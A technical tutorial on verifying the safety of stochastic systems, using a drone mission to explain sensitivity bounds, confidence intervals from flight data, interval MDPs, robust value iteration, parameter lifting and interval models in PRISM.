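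If missions end by themselves, the same argument gives a bound without a fixed N. The runs can separate only while the mission continues, and each step adds at most e to the chance that they do. The total is therefore at most e times the average number of steps per mission in the verified model. For our drone that average is 10.05 steps, counting the occasional visit to Hazard, so an error of 0.0001 changes the probability of ever crashing by at most about 0.001. The bound requires that Done and Crash end the mission in both models.

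### A bound for models with the same transitions

Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, gives a bound that needs neither a time limit nor a known mission length. It compares two models with the same support, meaning that every transition possible in one is possible in the other. The probability of ever reaching a bad state then differs by at most

(1 + distance/η)^(2|S|) − 1,

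where the distance is the largest change in any transition probability, η is the smallest positive transition probability in the verified model, and |S| is the number of states. The theorem also covers much more general models, including games between two players.

The bound follows from the formula pc/(d + pc), whose numerator and denominator are both sums of products of probabilities, with no minus signs. In a chain with |S| states, each product has at most |S| factors. If every probability changes by a factor of at most 1 + r, each sum changes by a factor of at most (1 + r)^|S|, and their ratio by a factor of at most (1 + r)^(2|S|). Setting r to the distance divided by η makes it large enough for every transition.

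When p changes by 0.0001, the distance is 0.0001, η is 0.01 and |S| is 4. The bound is 1.01⁸ − 1, or 0.083, while the true change is about 0.00005. The bound is more than 1,600 times too large, and it can't support a claim that allows only 0.01.

Much of the excess comes from the last step of the proof, which replaces the probability of the bad event with 1. Stopping one step earlier gives a tighter bound for rare events, and the new crash probability is then at most 1.083 times the old one, or 0.0054. The same reasoning shows that the mission's claim still holds if every transition probability is within a factor of 1.09 of its true value, even if all of them are off at the same time.

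The table compares the bounds for the change of 0.0001 in p. The middle column shows the largest increase in crash probability that each method allows. The true increase is 0.00005.

| Method | Largest increase | Claim certified? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatterjee's bound as a factor | 0.0004 | Yes |
| Per-step error times average mission length | 0.0010 | Yes |
| Horizon bound for 100 steps | 0.010 | No |
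| Chatterjee's bound as a difference | 0.083 | No |

Large models remain a problem because, with a million states, the factor stays below 2 only if every probability is right to about three parts in ten million. Chatterjee shows that some growth with the number of states is unavoidable, using a walker who starts in the middle of a line and steps left or right with equal probability until reaching one end. The walker reaches the left end half the time. On a line of 201 positions, raising the chance of a left step from 0.500 to 0.501 raises the chance of reaching the left end to about 0.60. For a particular model, calculating the exact worst case over intervals of probabilities usually gives a much tighter bound than any of these general formulas.

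### When the model is missing a transition

Chatterjee's bound fails completely without equal support, as an example with two states shows. In the verified model, a system in the safe state stays there forever, so the probability of ever reaching the bad state is 0. If the deployed system instead moves from the safe state to the bad one with probability ε > 0 at each step, the chance that it is still safe after N steps is (1 − ε)ᴺ, which shrinks towards zero as N grows, however small ε is. The probability of ever reaching the bad state is therefore 1, and a smaller ε only delays the failure.

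The mission has such a weak point in Done, because the model assumes that a drone that has landed stays safe forever. If a parked drone could restart and crash with probability one in a million per step, the probability of ever crashing would be 1. A claim with a time limit changes much less, because over 100 steps this adds at most 0.0001 to the crash probability. Someone who can't rule out every small chance of a crash that the model omits should therefore prefer a claim about a fixed period to one about all future time.

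Chatterjee argues that equal support is often realistic, since people usually know which variables an action can change, even if they don't know how often it changes them. This seems reasonable for a well-understood machine. But Chapar's designers omitted lost and repeated packets from their model of the verified data store, though both are common.

A missing transition can also break the claim in a system whose missions always end. Suppose that a gust can throw the drone from Working straight into the ground with probability q = 0.001 per step, with the chance of staying in Working reduced to match. The formula becomes

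w = (q + pc) / (d + q + pc) = 0.0015 / 0.1015 ≈ 0.0148.

About 15 missions in 1,000 now end in a crash instead of five, and the claim fails.

An analyst who thinks of the gust can add q to the model as a parameter with the value zero and differentiate as before. The derivative is 9.9, which is 20 times the derivative in p. Both transitions have the same number of opportunities to occur, but a gust always causes a crash, while a visit to Hazard usually does not. The analyst can repeat this calculation for every pair of states that the model does not connect to find which missing transitions would do the most harm.

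The bound based on mission length covers the gust without requiring anyone to identify it. A per-step error of 0.001 over an average of 10.05 steps adds at most 0.0101, so the crash probability is at most 0.0151, close to the true 0.0148. But the bound is useful only if the per-step error is already known to be at most 0.001. Even if p, c and d are exactly right, the claim holds only if direct crashes happen on fewer than about one in 2,000 steps spent in Working, and showing this requires flight data.

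## Turning data into bounds on the unknown dynamics

Suppose engineers fly the drone and record every transition. Of 1,000 steps that start in Working, ten lead to Hazard. The observed frequency is 0.01, which matches the model, but a drone with a true p of 0.015 would produce ten or fewer hazards about 12% of the time. The data are therefore compatible with a range of values for p, and the safety claim should hold for all of them.

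The Clopper–Pearson interval gives such a range. For a 95% interval, it excludes a value of p if that value gives a count of ten or lower a probability under 2.5%, or a count of ten or higher a probability under 2.5%. The upper end is the p that solves

Σₖ₌₀¹⁰ C(1000, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.025,

and the interval runs from 0.0048 to 0.0183. The 95% is a confidence level. If the engineers repeated the whole series of flights many times and computed an interval each time, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true p. It is not the probability that this drone is safe.

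With p = 0.0183 and the other numbers as in the model, the crash probability is 0.0091, so the claim that it is at most 0.01 still holds.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler interval, the observed frequency plus or minus √(ln(2/δ) / 2n), where n is the number of samples and δ is the allowed chance of error. Here the interval is 0.01 ± 0.043, and its upper end of 0.053 allows a crash probability of 0.026. Hoeffding's interval has the same width whatever the frequency, so it must be wide enough for frequencies near one half, where counts vary most. This makes it wider than necessary for rare events. The engineers would need nearly 18,000 steps to bring Hoeffding's upper bound on p below 0.0202, the largest value for which the claim holds.

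Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) report in *What Are the Odds?* that Hoeffding's inequality was the usual way to compute confidence intervals in statistical model checking, which verifies systems from sampled runs. They reduced the number of samples needed by up to a factor of 100 by using tighter intervals and exploiting the model's structure.

### The dangerous states have the least data

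The same 1,000 steps produced only ten visits to Hazard. Suppose none of them ended in a crash. If c is 0.05, this would happen 60% of the time. But the upper bound on c solves (1 − c)¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives c = 0.31. With p = 0.01, that allows a crash probability of 0.03, three times the claimed limit.

A policy that avoids danger well also collects little data about it. If the true value of c is 0.05, the engineers might see seven crashes in 140 visits, which is just enough to bring the upper bound on c below 0.101, the largest value for which the claim holds. Those visits would take about 14,000 steps from Working, and the crashes would use up seven drones. Thirty-five visits without a crash would also be enough, but the chance of that is only 17%.

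A simulator can start every run in Hazard, so 140 visits are easy to collect, but they provide an estimate of the simulator's c rather than the drone's. Engineers can sometimes cause the hazard on purpose, for instance by switching off a motor above a net. This helps if the induced hazard is as dangerous as the natural one.

The engineers could also skip the model and count missions. If 299 missions in a row end safely, the crash probability is at most 0.01 with 95% confidence. But a drone as safe as the model predicts would pass this test less than a quarter of the time, and the engineers couldn't tell from the result which part of the system to improve or how a new policy would perform. Data about individual transitions remain useful when the policy changes, if the engineers recorded each action.

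### Making all the intervals hold at once

A proof that uses many intervals needs all of them to be correct. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, a model with 20 intervals contains one wrong interval on average. The standard remedy is to divide the total allowed error probability, δ, among the intervals. If each of k intervals has at most a δ/k chance of being wrong, the chance that any of them is wrong is at most δ, because the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities. This holds even if the errors are related.

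Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, describe the usual division, in which every combination of state, action and successor gets an equal share:

γ = δ / (|S| · |A| · |S|),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For the mission this would mean 16 shares. But only d, p and c are unknown, and the other probabilities follow because each row adds up to 1, so three shares of 1.67% are enough. Even this small division matters. The upper bound on p rises from 0.0183 to 0.0204, which allows a crash probability of 0.0101, and the claim now fails on p alone. The upper bound on c rises to 0.38. The next section explains how to find the worst case over all the intervals together.

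If we divide δ equally among k intervals, the number of samples each interval needs grows slowly with k. In Hoeffding's formula, that number is proportional to ln(2k/δ) for a given width. With δ = 0.05, each of 10,000 intervals needs 3.5 times as many samples as a single interval would.

An engineer who needs an upper bound of 0.0202 but gets 0.0204 might fly a few hundred more steps and compute it again. Repeating this until the bound is low enough invalidates the confidence level, because it favours samples that happen to give low bounds. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, prove that for some transition probabilities, someone who keeps recomputing a standard interval will almost surely eventually get one that misses the true value. They find that this mistake invalidates the correctness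 proofs of most earlier methods that alternate between sampling and verification.

The simplest way to avoid the problem is to fix the number of steps in advance. Engineers who want to check the data several times can also divide the error allowance among the planned checks. Another option is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals designed to all hold at once however long sampling continues, so engineers can stop whenever they like. Kueffner and colleagues report that their implementation needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best method.

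### Transitions that nobody has observed

The previous section considered a gust that throws the drone from Working straight into the ground with probability q per step. With the other numbers as in the model, the claim holds only if q is below about 0.00051. The engineers have never seen such a crash, but q could still be above zero.

If an event has not happened in n steps, only the upper bound on its probability q matters, so the whole 5% can go to that side. The bound solves (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives roughly 3/n. After 1,000 steps, q could still be 0.003, which allows a crash probability of 0.034. The bound falls below 0.00051 after about 5,900 steps, or 590 missions. About three of those missions would crash by way of Hazard, but q counts only direct crashes. If one direct crash occurred, the engineers would need about 9,300 steps in total to reach the same bound.

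No amount of flight data can rule out the parked drone restart discussed in the previous section, because the upper bound on its probability never reaches zero. Kueffner and colleagues state that finite data cannot in general support a guarantee about unlimited time unless people know which transitions are possible or know a minimum size for every positive probability. That knowledge has to come from outside the data, such as from a rule that someone removes the battery after every landing.

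Many methods leave unobserved transitions out of the model. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, call an interval MDP stable if every transition either is impossible or has a lower probability bound above zero. They note that stable models are easier to verify against complex specifications, and that models learned from experience are naturally stable because every observed transition gets a positive probability. But a proof about such a model also assumes that transitions never observed are impossible, and anyone who relies on the proof should list this among its assumptions.

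If the drone has never visited a state, there are no counts for it, so Schnitzer and colleagues use the interval from 0 to 1 for the probability of each successor. The proof must then cover the possibility that the state leads straight to a crash.

### Cutting a continuous system into cells

A real drone has a continuous position and speed, so it never visits exactly the same state twice, and engineers can't estimate transition probabilities by counting what happens after repeated visits to a state. They usually divide the state space into a finite number of cells and treat each cell as one state of an interval MDP. The interval for moving from one cell to another must then contain the true probability of that move from every point in the first cell. Most of those points never appear in the data, so the engineers need an assumption about how the drone's behavior there relates to its behavior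 at the points that do.

One option is to assume that the equations of motion are known and linear and only the noise is unknown. *A Stability-Based Abstraction Framework for Reach-Avoid Control of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2024) describes this as a middle route between methods that need a full model and methods that need only data.

In the drone's case, the noise is wind. Because the noise is added to the predicted movement, the engineers can recover each gust by subtracting the predicted position from the observed one. They can add that gust to the prediction for any other starting point, so each recorded step helps bound the transitions out of every cell. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (Badings, 2023) builds interval MDPs from noise samples without assuming any particular noise distribution, and reports results for models with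 hundreds of millions of transitions. The method relies on the equations being right and on the wind behaving the same way everywhere.

Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, drop the known equations. They assume instead that the engineers know a Lipschitz constant L for the dynamics, so that

|f(x₁, u, η) − f(x₂, u, η)| ≤ L · |x₁ − x₂|,

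where f gives the next state, u is the control input and η is the noise. In words, two drones that start close together and meet the same gust also end up close together.

As an example, a drone moves along a line divided into cells one metre wide, with L = 1. A recorded step starts at 0.5 metres, in the middle of the first cell, and ends at 3.4 metres. Any other starting point in that cell is at most half a metre away, so with the same gust the drone would have ended between 2.9 and 3.9 metres, in either the cell from 2 to 3 or the cell from 3 to 4. The step therefore adds one to the highest possible count for both cells and nothing to the lowest possible count for either. The Clopper–Pearson formula turns the lowest count into a lower bound on the transition probability and the highest count into an upper bound.

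Smaller starting regions reduce this ambiguity. If the engineers divide the first cell into three parts, a step from the middle of a part represents starting points at most a sixth of a metre away. The possible landing points then lie between 3.23 and 3.57 metres, all in one cell. Nazeri and colleagues found that their guarantee for a car in a maze was vacuous without such a division. With nine parts per cell, they got a useful guarantee, but needed 200 million samples for a model with only 144 cells. They gave each interval an error probability of 0.05/10,000, so all 8,199 intervals hold simultaneously with at least 95% confidence.

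Unobserved transitions are a particular problem. With 1,000 samples from a cell, a 95% interval for a destination never reached has an upper bound of about 0.004. If there are 1,000 such destinations, the bounds together allow the drone to go to one of them every time. *DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026), a software tool based on the same construction, solves this with two separate batches of samples. It uses the first to choose a box of likely destinations, and the second to compute intervals for cells inside the box and a single bound on the chance of landing outside it. The proof treats landing outside the box as failure.

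The tool chooses a policy and computes a lower bound on its probability of success, here with 99.9% confidence. The table shows how this bound depends on the number of samples taken for each pair of cell and action.

| Task | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples | 100,000 samples | Success in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a temperature in range | 0.021 | 0.302 | 0.548 | 0.993 |
| Driving a car up a steep hill | 0.055 | 0.770 | 0.974 | 1.000 |
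| Steering a vehicle to a goal | 0.474 | 0.937 | 0.993 | 1.000 |

A low bound can therefore result from too little data or too coarse a model rather than a bad policy. The bound of 0.974 for the car required about 75 billion samples, which a laptop generated and processed in 17 minutes. Nobody could collect that many from a real vehicle. When the samples come from a simulator, the guarantee applies to the simulator, and someone still has to show that the simulator matches the vehicle.

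The data cannot verify the Lipschitz constant either. Between any two recorded starting points, the dynamics could change more sharply than L allows, for example where a drone leaves the shelter of a building. *Formal Verification of Unknown Stochastic Systems via Non-parametric Estimation* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) estimates a related constant, which limits how quickly the distribution of the next state changes. The upper bound is only asymptotic, so it becomes reliable as the data grow without limit. With n data points and d state variables, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(3+d)), so halving it for a system with six variables takes 512 times as much data. It is usually better to derive L from physical limits, such as the strongest wind gradient in which the drone may fly, and to list it as a premise.

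### Learning parameters that several transitions share

Each interval so far has used only the counts for its own transition, but many transitions have a common cause, so data about one can tighten the bounds on the others. Suppose a drone in Hazard crashes only if a motor fails to restart. If the engineers test 1,000 restarts on the ground and 50 fail, the 95% interval for c is 0.037 to 0.065, compared with an upper bound of 0.31 from the ten visits to Hazard. This assumes that restarts fail as often in the air as on the ground.

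Pooling counts like this works only when two transitions have exactly the same probability. Schnitzer and colleagues extend the idea to probabilities that are different formulas in the same unknown parameters. One of their examples is a Mars rover that receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, the chance that a command arrives is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where the weights v₁ and v₂ are known and the reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂ are not. The method has three steps:

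1. Compute an interval from l to u for each distinct formula, using the pooled counts.
2. Keep only the values of θ₁ and θ₂ for which l ≤ v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ ≤ u at every position.
3. Find the lowest and highest value that each formula can take over the remaining θ₁ and θ₂, and use these as the new interval.

The new intervals are never wider than the old ones, and they can be narrow even for positions that the rover has never visited. The researchers compared them with pooling alone on the same 100,000 simulated runs, at 99.9% confidence:

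| Model | Quantity | Bounds from pooling alone | Bounds from shared parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover, smallest version | Probability of success | 0 to 0.797 | 0.488 to 0.515 |
| Aircraft, largest version | Probability of success | 0.628 to 0.920 | 0.754 to 0.850 |
| Betting game, largest version | Expected reward | 17.5 to 263 | 56.5 to 65.5 |

For the rover, the computation took 115 seconds instead of 92. It becomes impractical when a model has very many distinct formulas, and one model with 185,209 of them exceeded the two-hour limit.

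These gains depend on the formulas being right. If they are wrong, the method can produce narrow intervals that don't contain the true dynamics. The method does offer a partial check. If the formulas are right, the probability that no parameter values satisfy all the constraints is at most δ, so finding no such values is evidence against the formulas. However, some parameter values may satisfy all the constraints even when the formulas are wrong.

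### What breaks the statistics

All of these intervals assume that each step from a given state is an independent draw with the same probabilities. Steps from a single flight can meet this condition because, as Kueffner and colleagues note, the Markov property lets an analyst treat each state-action pair separately, even when the samples come from whole runs. But if the real drone has a relevant condition that the model omits, such as wind that persists for several minutes, hazards will arrive in clusters. If they always came in bursts of five, the ten hazards would be only two independent events, and the upper bound on p would rise from 0.018 to roughly 0.036.

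Drift causes a different error. Suppose that a fifth of the steps took place in gusty weather with p = 0.05, and the rest in calm weather with p = 0. The interval from 0.0048 to 0.0183 describes the average of 0.01 well but contains neither real value. On a gusty day the crash probability is 0.024. More data from the same mixture would narrow the interval around 0.01 and make the result look more certain. Engineers can look for drift by comparing counts from different days, but this covers only weather that has already occurred.

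An interval can also be wrong for a new policy if the data came from a different one. In the first section's example, a policy that splits its steps equally between the short and long routes has p = 0.01. A new policy that always takes the short route has p = 0.02, which lies outside the interval computed from the old policy's flights. The engineers can avoid this by recording the action at each step and computing a separate interval for each action. They then have only about 500 steps on the short route, and no data on actions the old policy never took.

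Even separate intervals fail if the old policy used information that the model leaves out. A human pilot might have taken the short route only when the air looked calm. The counts would then measure the short route's safety in calm air, but the new policy would also fly it in a storm.

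## Proving safety for every system within the bounds

Suppose flight data give the following bounds on the mission's three unknown probabilities. The last column repeats the limits from the section on sensitivity, each of which holds when the other two probabilities equal their estimates.

| Parameter | Estimate | Lower bound | Upper bound | Claim fails when it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, Working to Hazard | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.02 | above 0.0202 |
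| c, Hazard to Crash | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.10 | above 0.101 |
| d, Working to Done | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | below 0.0495 |

The claim of at most one crash in 100 missions can be false even though each interval lies within its limit, because all three estimates can be wrong together. Checking one parameter at a time would miss this. With p = 0.02, c = 0.10 and d = 0.08, as in an earlier example, the crash probability is 0.0244.

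In a model with four states, we can see from the formula which combination is worst. This isn't possible with thousands of states, and there are far too many combinations to try them all, but an algorithm for interval MDPs can still find the worst case.

### A game against nature

In an interval MDP, each transition probability has only a lower and an upper bound. For each state and action, the lower bounds must add up to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1, since otherwise no valid probabilities would fit between them. With the policy fixed, the model becomes an interval Markov chain. The mission is one:

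| From | To | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Done | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Working | Hazard | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Working | Working | 0.86 | 0.915 |
| Hazard | Crash | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Hazard | Working | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The bounds on returning to Working follow from the others.

Suilen and colleagues describe such a model as a game between two players. The agent picks an action. Then an imaginary opponent called nature picks the probabilities of the next state, from anywhere within the intervals, and tries to make the outcome as bad as possible. A policy's guarantee is the highest crash probability that nature can force against it, and the best robust policy is the one that makes this number smallest:

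min over policies π, max over nature's choices θ, of the probability of a crash under π and θ.

The best robust policy may differ from the policy that is best under the estimates. Suppose the designer can send the drone along one of two routes. The first has an estimated crash probability of 0.005, but the bounds allow anything up to 0.0244. The second has an estimate of 0.008 and a worst case of 0.0095. Although the first route has the lower estimate, only the second meets the claim for every system within the bounds.

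### Robust value iteration

Value iteration is a standard way to compute reachability probabilities by repeatedly updating a number for each state. The robust version adds nature's choice to every update:

1. Give Crash the value 1 and every other state the value 0.
2. For each state and action, find the probabilities within the intervals that make the average of the successors' current values as high as possible.
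3. Make this average the state's new value. If the policy isn't fixed, use the action with the lowest average.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values settle.

Only step 2 is new, and it has a simple solution. The algorithm sorts the successors from most to least dangerous according to their current values and assigns each one its lower-bound probability. It then gives the remaining probability to the most dangerous successor until that successor reaches its upper bound, then to the next, and so on until none is left.

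In the Working row, Hazard is the most dangerous successor, followed by Working and then Done. Their lower bounds are 0.005, 0.86 and 0.08, which leaves 0.055 of probability to assign. Hazard gets 0.015 of this and reaches its upper bound of 0.02. Working gets the other 0.04 and rises to 0.90, and Done stays at 0.08. In the Hazard row, Crash gets all of the remaining 0.08 and rises to 0.10.

No other choice can be worse, because any other valid set of probabilities leaves some probability that could be shifted from a safer successor to a more dangerous one, which would raise the average or leave it unchanged.

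Bahmani and colleagues point out that the number of extreme probability distributions within the bounds can grow exponentially with the number of successors. A state with 21 successors, each with a probability between 1/42 and 3/42, has nearly 3.9 million. Sorting the successors from worst to best makes it possible to find the worst distribution without listing them all.

For the mission, the values develop as follows:

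| Updates | Value of Working | Value of Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1000 |
| 2 | 0.0020 | 0.1000 |
| 3 | 0.0038 | 0.1018 |
| 8 | 0.0109 | 0.1087 |
| 50 | 0.0240 | 0.1216 |
| 100 | 0.0244 | 0.1219 |

The value after n updates is the worst-case probability of a crash within n steps. It rises above 0.01 at the eighth update, so we know by then that the bounds don't prove the claim.

The values rise towards the answer, so stopping early underestimates the crash probability, which is the dangerous direction for an error. Every mission ends in Done or Crash, so we can check the result by running the same procedure on the probability of reaching Done, with nature now minimising it. After 100 updates this probability is at least 0.9754, so the crash probability is at most 0.0246.

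Bahmani and colleagues handle the problem more generally by keeping a lower and an upper value for each state. The upper values can get stuck, as in one example where an upper value stays at 1 forever while the lower value settles at 0.1. They therefore multiply the upper values by a number slightly below 1 at every update. This makes the result slightly pessimistic about safety, but never too optimistic.

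They also give an exact method that improves nature's strategy directly. It fixes a choice of probabilities, solves the resulting ordinary MDP, lets nature choose again using the new values, and repeats until the values stop changing. For the mission, this takes one improvement. If we start from the estimates, Hazard is more dangerous than Working, which is more dangerous than Done, so nature picks p = 0.02, c = 0.10 and d = 0.08. Solving the chain then gives 0.0244 and leaves the order of the states unchanged, so nature cannot improve its choice further.

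### What the worst case says about the deployed system

If the same procedure minimizes the crash probability instead, it gives 0.0008, so the crash probability of any system within the bounds lies between 0.0008 and 0.0244. This range neither proves nor refutes the claim that the probability is at most 0.01. The verified model, with its exact numbers, meets the claim, but it is only one of the systems that the data allow so far.

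*Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) states the theorem that carries a bound like this over to the deployed system, and does so for whole families of Markov chains. If every transition probability of the true system lies within its interval, then the system's probability of reaching the bad states lies between the best and the worst case. This is because the true system is one of the systems the intervals allow, and the worst case is the maximum over all of them. If all the intervals hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, the bound also holds with 95% confidence.

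The theorem also covers some systems that change during a mission. Suilen and colleagues distinguish two ways the probabilities can vary within their bounds. Under static uncertainty, a state has the same probabilities every time the run returns to it. Under dynamic uncertainty, the probabilities can change at every step, as in robust value iteration. For the probability of ever reaching a state in an interval Markov chain, both give the same worst case, so allowing the probabilities to change doesn't loosen the safety bound. The worst cases can differ in models where the policy can't observe the state directly.

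Bahmani and colleagues even let nature's choice depend on everything that has happened so far. The bound of 0.0244 therefore holds for a drone whose battery weakens with every visit to Hazard, as long as its chance of crashing there never exceeds 0.10. The proof about the original table did not cover such a drone. But the intervals must contain the probabilities under all conditions in which the drone flies, not just their average, so these bounds do not cover a gusty day with p = 0.05.

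To prove the claim, the engineers have to narrow the intervals. If they narrow only one and the other two parameters stay at their worst values, the claim requires p to be at most 0.0081, c at most 0.0404, or d at least 0.198. None of the current estimates meets its limit, so more data about one parameter would probably never be enough. Lowering the upper bounds on both p to 0.0125 and c to 0.064 would be enough, since the worst case would then be 0.0099.

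### When several probabilities share one unknown

Interval models can also produce a worst case that no real system could reach. Suppose a drone flies through two gaps between buildings. At each gap, the wind comes from the left with the same unknown probability v, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The drone crashes if the wind comes from the left at the first gap and from the right at the second. The probability of a crash is v(1 − v), which ranges from 0.24 at either end of the interval to 0.25 at v = 0.5.

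An interval model bounds the wind probabilities separately at each gap, between 0.4 and 0.6. It allows a 0.6 probability of wind from the left at the first gap and a 0.6 probability of wind from the right at the second, which gives a crash probability of 0.36. Using 0.4 for both gives 0.16. The upper value requires v to be 0.6 at one gap and 0.4 at the other, but v is the same at both. The interval model therefore can't be used to prove that the crash probability is at most 0.30, even though this is true for every possible v.

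This independence is called rectangularity. A set of possible models is rectangular if choosing the transition probabilities for one state and action never restricts the choice for another. Every interval MDP is rectangular, which makes it possible to find the worst case one state at a time. Suilen and colleagues report that, for convex sets of models, computing a policy's worst-case discounted reward takes polynomial time with rectangularity and is NP-hard without it.

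A weaker version lets nature's choices for different actions in the same state depend on each other, but not its choices for different states. What the agent can guarantee then depends on whether nature sees the action before choosing. In an example from Suilen and colleagues, changing a single unknown between 0.1 and 0.9 makes one action better and the other worse. The agent can guarantee an average reward of only 55 if nature sees the action first, but 75 if nature doesn't and the agent picks its action by tossing a coin. Weather doesn't depend on which route a drone takes, so assuming that nature sees the action first is too pessimistic for weather.

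The bound can be realistic even under independence. In the mission, each unknown affects only one state, so the worst case of 0.0244 comes from values of p, c and d that could occur together. A storm, for example, might well worsen all three at once.

### Parameter lifting

A parametric Markov chain can express that both gaps depend on the same v, but exact answers are then much harder to compute. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2026) compares how hard the problem is in three cases. If every probability can vary independently by up to ε, checking a reachability claim takes polynomial time. With a fixed number of shared parameters, the problem is in a class with no known polynomial-time method. With an unlimited number, the paper places it in the class of problems that ask whether a statement about polynomials holds for all real numbers.

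Parameter lifting avoids this by approximating. As *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (2022) describes, it first gives each state its own copy of every parameter. This makes the model rectangular again and can only widen the range of results, so any claim proved this way is also true of the original model. If the bound is too loose, the method splits the parameter range and checks each part separately, because the copies can't differ by much within a part.

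Splitting the range of v into equal parts gives these bounds on the crash probability:

| Parts | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.275 |
| 8 | 0.23 | 0.2625 |

Two parts are enough to prove that the maximum is at most 0.30. Proving that it is at most 0.26 takes more than eight equal parts, and proving that it is at most 0.25 would take infinitely many, because the true maximum is exactly 0.25.

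Splitting takes far more computation when there are many parameters. Halving the range of each of 20 parameters gives about a million parts. Heck and colleagues reduce the need for splitting by merging steps that depend on the same parameter. In the wind example, their method would replace the two steps with a single transition to Crash that has probability v(1 − v). Nature now chooses only once, and the interval for this transition is exactly 0.24 to 0.25.

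The paper's own example has the same structure, with a second parameter. The true maximum probability is 17.5%, but the plain interval model allows 29.4%. Proving that the probability stays below 20% takes at least six checks with splitting, or one after merging.

Both versions were tested on a range of standard models, with a 60-minute limit. On one family of models, the version with merging needed no splitting and finished within two seconds even with 100 parameters, while the version without merging ran out of time at five. Merging never increased the number of parts, but on some models it took more time than it saved.

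The same method can check many designs at once. One test covered a power-management controller with 16 yes-or-no design choices and two unknown probabilities. Checking all 65,536 designs separately took 699 seconds. Checking them with the choices treated as extra parameters took 0.62 seconds, because one check often settled many designs.

Splitting is also useful when a claim fails for part of the range. Salmani and Katoen describe how parameter lifting divides the parameter space into safe, unsafe and unknown regions. In the mission, every system within the bounds that has p ≤ 0.0125 and c ≤ 0.064 satisfies the claim, and every system with p ≥ 0.016 and c ≥ 0.08 violates it. The remaining region needs further splitting. Engineers can use a map like this to see what their next measurements would have to show.

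### Transitions that might be impossible

The previous section introduced stable interval MDPs, in which every transition is either impossible or has a lower bound above zero. The mission is stable, but it would no longer be stable if the engineers added the gust that causes a direct crash, because the lower bound on its probability is zero. If the upper bound is 0.0005, adding the gust raises the worst-case crash probability from 0.0244 to 0.0303.

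A lower bound of zero on a transition probability only slightly complicates a claim about ever reaching Crash. The equations for the worst or best case can then have more than one solution, because the probabilities chosen within the bounds may keep the run within a group of states forever. Heck and colleagues restore a single solution by merging each such group into one state.

Zeros matter more for claims about long-run behaviour, such as "the drone keeps returning to its charging pad and never crashes". Bahmani and colleagues show in a September 2026 paper that ordinary MDP methods still work for these claims when the model is stable, but unstable models need methods designed for games.

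Software usually checks a long-run property by translating it into an automaton, a machine that reads the run and tracks the run's progress. Many automata can guess, which keeps them small. For the property "the drone eventually reaches its target and stays there", an automaton can guess at some point that the drone will never leave the target again. Guessing works in an ordinary MDP, where only chance decides what happens after each action.

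In an unstable model, nature could keep the probability of a gust at zero until the automaton has guessed that the drone will stay at its target, and then raise it. The check would then give a wrong answer, so it needs an automaton whose guesses remain correct whatever an opponent does next. Such automata can be exponentially larger than those used for ordinary MDPs. In a stable model, nature can make a gust less likely but can't reduce its probability to zero, and the researchers prove that the automata used for ordinary MDPs remain correct.

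For stable models, the calculation has two parts:

1. Find the states from which the policy can satisfy the property with probability 1. This depends only on which transitions exist, so any probabilities within the intervals give the same answer.
2. Use robust value iteration, or the exact method described earlier, to compute the worst-case probability of reaching those states.

Applying this recipe to an unstable model can give the wrong number. Bahmani and colleagues construct a model in which the controller has two actions. The first reaches a state of certain success with probability 1/3 and otherwise fails. The second lets nature keep sending the controller back to its starting state, but going back forever counts as success. Always choosing the second action guarantees success with probability 2/3. The recipe would give 1/3 because it computes only the chance of reaching a state of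 certain success.

The researchers tested their algorithms on models of a drone and a spacecraft. The drone models had 787 to 2,430 states and up to 14.9 million transitions, and the spacecraft models had up to 7,200 states and 6 million transitions. Both algorithms handled all the models, with similar running times. On a model with 1,600 states, the exact method converged after about five rounds and agreed with value iteration. The properties that took the most computation included reaching a target, staying there and never getting stuck. All the models were stable, so the experiments don't show how much computation the game methods need in practice.

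Whether a model is stable often depends on the method used to build it. According to Bahmani and colleagues, the previous section's method for known linear dynamics gives stable models if there are enough samples. The method based on a Lipschitz constant can give lower bounds of zero because it has to allow for unobserved landing points.

### Checking interval models with PRISM and Storm

PRISM has supported interval Markov chains and interval MDPs since version 4.8, released in July 2023. The current version, PRISM 4.11, dates from 9 October 2026. Its users write an interval wherever a probability would normally go. With the states numbered 0 for Working, 1 for Hazard, 2 for Crash and 3 for Done, the two uncertain rows of the mission are:

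```
[] s=0 -> [0.08,0.12]:(s'=3) + [0.005,0.02]:(s'=1) + [0.86,0.915]:(s'=0);
[] s=1 -> [0.02,0.10]:(s'=2) + [0.90,0.98]:(s'=0);
```

The query `Pmax=? [ F s=2 ]` then computes the worst-case probability of reaching Crash, and `Pmin` gives the best case. PRISM's *Uncertain Models* manual page explains that if the model also has actions to choose from, the query needs two `min` or `max` terms, the first for the policy and the second for nature. `Pminmax` therefore gives the worst-case crash probability under the best robust policy. PRISM can also check expected rewards and properties in linear temporal logic, a standard language for describing long-run behaviour.

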